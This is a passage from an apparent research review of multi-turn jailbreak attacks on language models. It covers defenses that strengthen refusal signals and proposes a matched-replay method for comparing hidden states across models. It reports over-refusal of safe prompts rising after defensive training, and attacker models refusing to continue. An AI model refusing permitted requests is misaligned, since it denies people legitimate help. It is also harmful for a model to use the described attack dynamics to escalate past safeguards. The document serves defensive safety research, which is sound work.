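For the harmful replies, the method picks a few positions and lowers the probability of the harmful token and its most likely alternatives at each one. If it lowered only the harmful token, the model might express the same content in different words.

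The average success rate of seven multi-turn attacks against Llama-3.1-8B fell from 59.9% to 27.1%. Crescendo's success rate fell from 56% to 31%, and ActorAttack's from 58% to 22%. Refusals of safe XSTest prompts rose from 5.5% to 17.2%. A milder setting lowered these refusals to 12.2%, with an average attack success rate of 31.3%.

When the researchers used an ordinary copy instead of the one without refusal, average attack success rose to 42.1%. This suggests the refusal signal was important to the method, although the change also disrupted a normalization step, which may explain some of the rise. Nobody has measured the trained model's hidden states during a conversation, so it isn't known whether the training prevents the fall in the refusal signal or makes the model refuse despite it.

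Li, Li and colleagues also retrained X-Boundary on their 400 examples. On average, the retrained version gave no protection, and attacks succeeded 60.9% of the time. This suggests that the geometry X-Boundary produces depends heavily on its training examples, though it is not a fair test of the original method, which used far more data, including answers obtained through multi-turn attacks.

The largest models in the study have 27 billion parameters. For Qwen-3.6-27B, one training method lowered average attack success from 47.1% to 34.4%, while every other method raised it. Qwen-3.5-27B has no usable baseline because the paper lists the same seven multi-turn success rates for the untrained model as for Llama-3.1-8B, probably by mistake.

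### Why models are hard to compare

An adaptive attacker writes a different conversation for each model. If one model refuses at turn 2 and another answers, the attacker will send them different third messages, and by turn 5 the two conversations may have little in common. A difference in hidden states could then come from the text rather than the models.

A target that refuses politely may face a weaker attack, because its tone can influence the attacking model. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley found that the attacker gradually adopted the target's cooperative tone because the target's polite, articulate replies, including refusals, filled more of the attacker's context. Owiredu-Ashley then shortened the conversations from 30 turns to 10 and told the attacker not to mirror the target, but the attacker still refused to continue in three cases.

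*MultiTurnPSB* (2026), a study of multi-turn attacks on medical AI, reports the same problem with Claude Sonnet as the attacker. Sonnet's refusal rate rose from 8% at turn 2 to 54% at turn 4. This contaminated the results for the later turns, because a safe reply is poor evidence of resistance when the attacker has refused to continue.

In the same study, GPT-4o-mini attacked both GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It generated its messages during each conversation, so the two models did not face the same conversations. The share of unsafe replies from GPT-4.1-mini rose from 34.8% at turn 1 to 77.7% at turn 2 and then stayed about level. The share of Claude's replies that explicitly identified the manipulation rose from 0.9% at turn 1 to 38.8% at turn 4, which looks like growing resistance.

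The choice of which conversations to analyze also distorts the comparison. Many studies keep only successful attacks, so their data on a robust model come from the few conversations in which it failed, and these may be unusual. Even if a study keeps every attempt, its averages can still be skewed when attacks stop as soon as they succeed, because the average at turn 6 then covers only conversations in which the model resisted for the first five turns.

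Finally, projections from different models have no common scale, and the models also differ in their most informative layer and their template tokens. Husieva and Alvarez rightly compute every direction within each model's own hidden-state space, so only relative measures such as the AUROC can be compared across models. Comparing one model under Crescendo with another under a role-play attack would be even less reliable, because Li and colleagues found that different attacks take the same model along different paths.

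### A matched replay

Researchers could avoid most of these problems by giving every model the same conversations:

1. Collect attacks written against each model in the comparison, in equal numbers, and keep the failures. A conversation that defeated Llama was shaped around Llama's replies, so using only those would put Llama at a disadvantage.
2. Run every conversation through every model in that model's own chat template, to the same number of turns, whether or not the model has already complied.
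3. At each turn, measure harmfulness and refusal at their usual tokens, along directions computed in each model from the same set of single prompts.
4. At each turn, sample ten replies and record the share that refuse. All ten start from the same hidden state, so a single reply labeled "refused" or "complied" would hide how close the decision was.
5. Do the same with benign conversations of equal length, including some that move step by step towards a harmless goal.

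The benign conversations provide the missing scale. If p is a model's projection at turn t, and b and s are the mean and standard deviation of its projections in benign conversations at that turn, then

z = (p − b) / s

gives the distance from ordinary conversation in that model's own units. Suppose benign conversations average 2 in model A, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and 20 in model B, with a standard deviation of 10. An attack that projects to 3 in A and 30 in B has moved ten times as far in B by the raw numbers. But z is 2 in A and 1 in B, so by each model's own standard the attack stands out more in A.

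This needs enough benign conversations to estimate s well. The estimate would typically be off by about 13% with 30 conversations per turn, and by about 5% with 200. Researchers should also include direct harmful requests at the same depth, because z doesn't measure how close an attack comes to a direct request.

The main comparison is between resisted and successful attempts on the same model, with the same goal, at the same turn. Matching the turn matters because, as Ozmen and Majumdar found, the number of turns alone can separate failed attacks from successful ones almost perfectly. Suppose that at turn 4, resisted attempts have an average z of 2.1 for harmfulness and 1.8 for refusal, and successful attempts have 2.0 and 0.4. The harmfulness signal is nearly the same in both groups, and only the refusal signal clearly differs. If the successful attempts instead averaged 0.3 for harmfulness,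 the model would be representing those attacks as largely benign.

The same data allow comparisons between models. When one model refuses a message and another answers it, the difference must come from how the models process the message, since the text is identical.

Keeping the original replies in a conversation gives every model the same text, but each model then reads replies it might never have written. Keeping only the user's messages and letting each model write its own replies is more realistic, but the conversations then diverge. Running both versions would show how much a model's own replies contribute to its resistance.

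Neither version shows how well a model would withstand a live attacker. Two of the seven attacks in the contrastive-erasure study replay fixed user messages. On Qwen-3.5-9B, training cut the success rate of one of them from 63.7% to 17.1%, but cut that of X-Teaming, which adapts to the model's replies, only from 95.0% to 76.7%. Replays are good for comparing hidden states, but live attacks are better for ranking models by robustness.

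Husieva and Alvarez already have much of the material, but they would need to run each model's conversations through the other two models and sample replies at every turn.

### Larger models and reasoning models

Husieva and Alvarez acknowledge that their three models are about the same size, so their results can't show whether drift changes with scale. No study appears to have followed the harmfulness and refusal directions turn by turn in a model with more than 9 billion parameters, or in a reasoning model of any size.

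Some related measurements exist for models with up to 70 billion parameters. Kulkarni recorded hidden states at every turn but did not record whether the models would have complied. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues tracked persona drift, mostly in conversations that weren't attacks.

For reasoning models, the closest study is *When the Chain of Thought Knows Better* (2026). One attacking model held 450 conversations of 15 turns each with three open reasoning models, producing 6,750 turns with visible reasoning. The study used the same attacker throughout so that differences would come from the target or the framing, but the attacker replied to what each target wrote, so the conversations were not matched. Written reasoning is only an indirect guide to hidden states, but because the models are open, researchers could replay the conversations and read the hidden states just before and after the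 reasoning in each turn to see whether a refusal signal fades during it.

Outsiders can see only the replies of closed models such as Claude and GPT. The developers of these models could run the matched replay internally, which would be especially informative because some of the models resist most escalation attacks.
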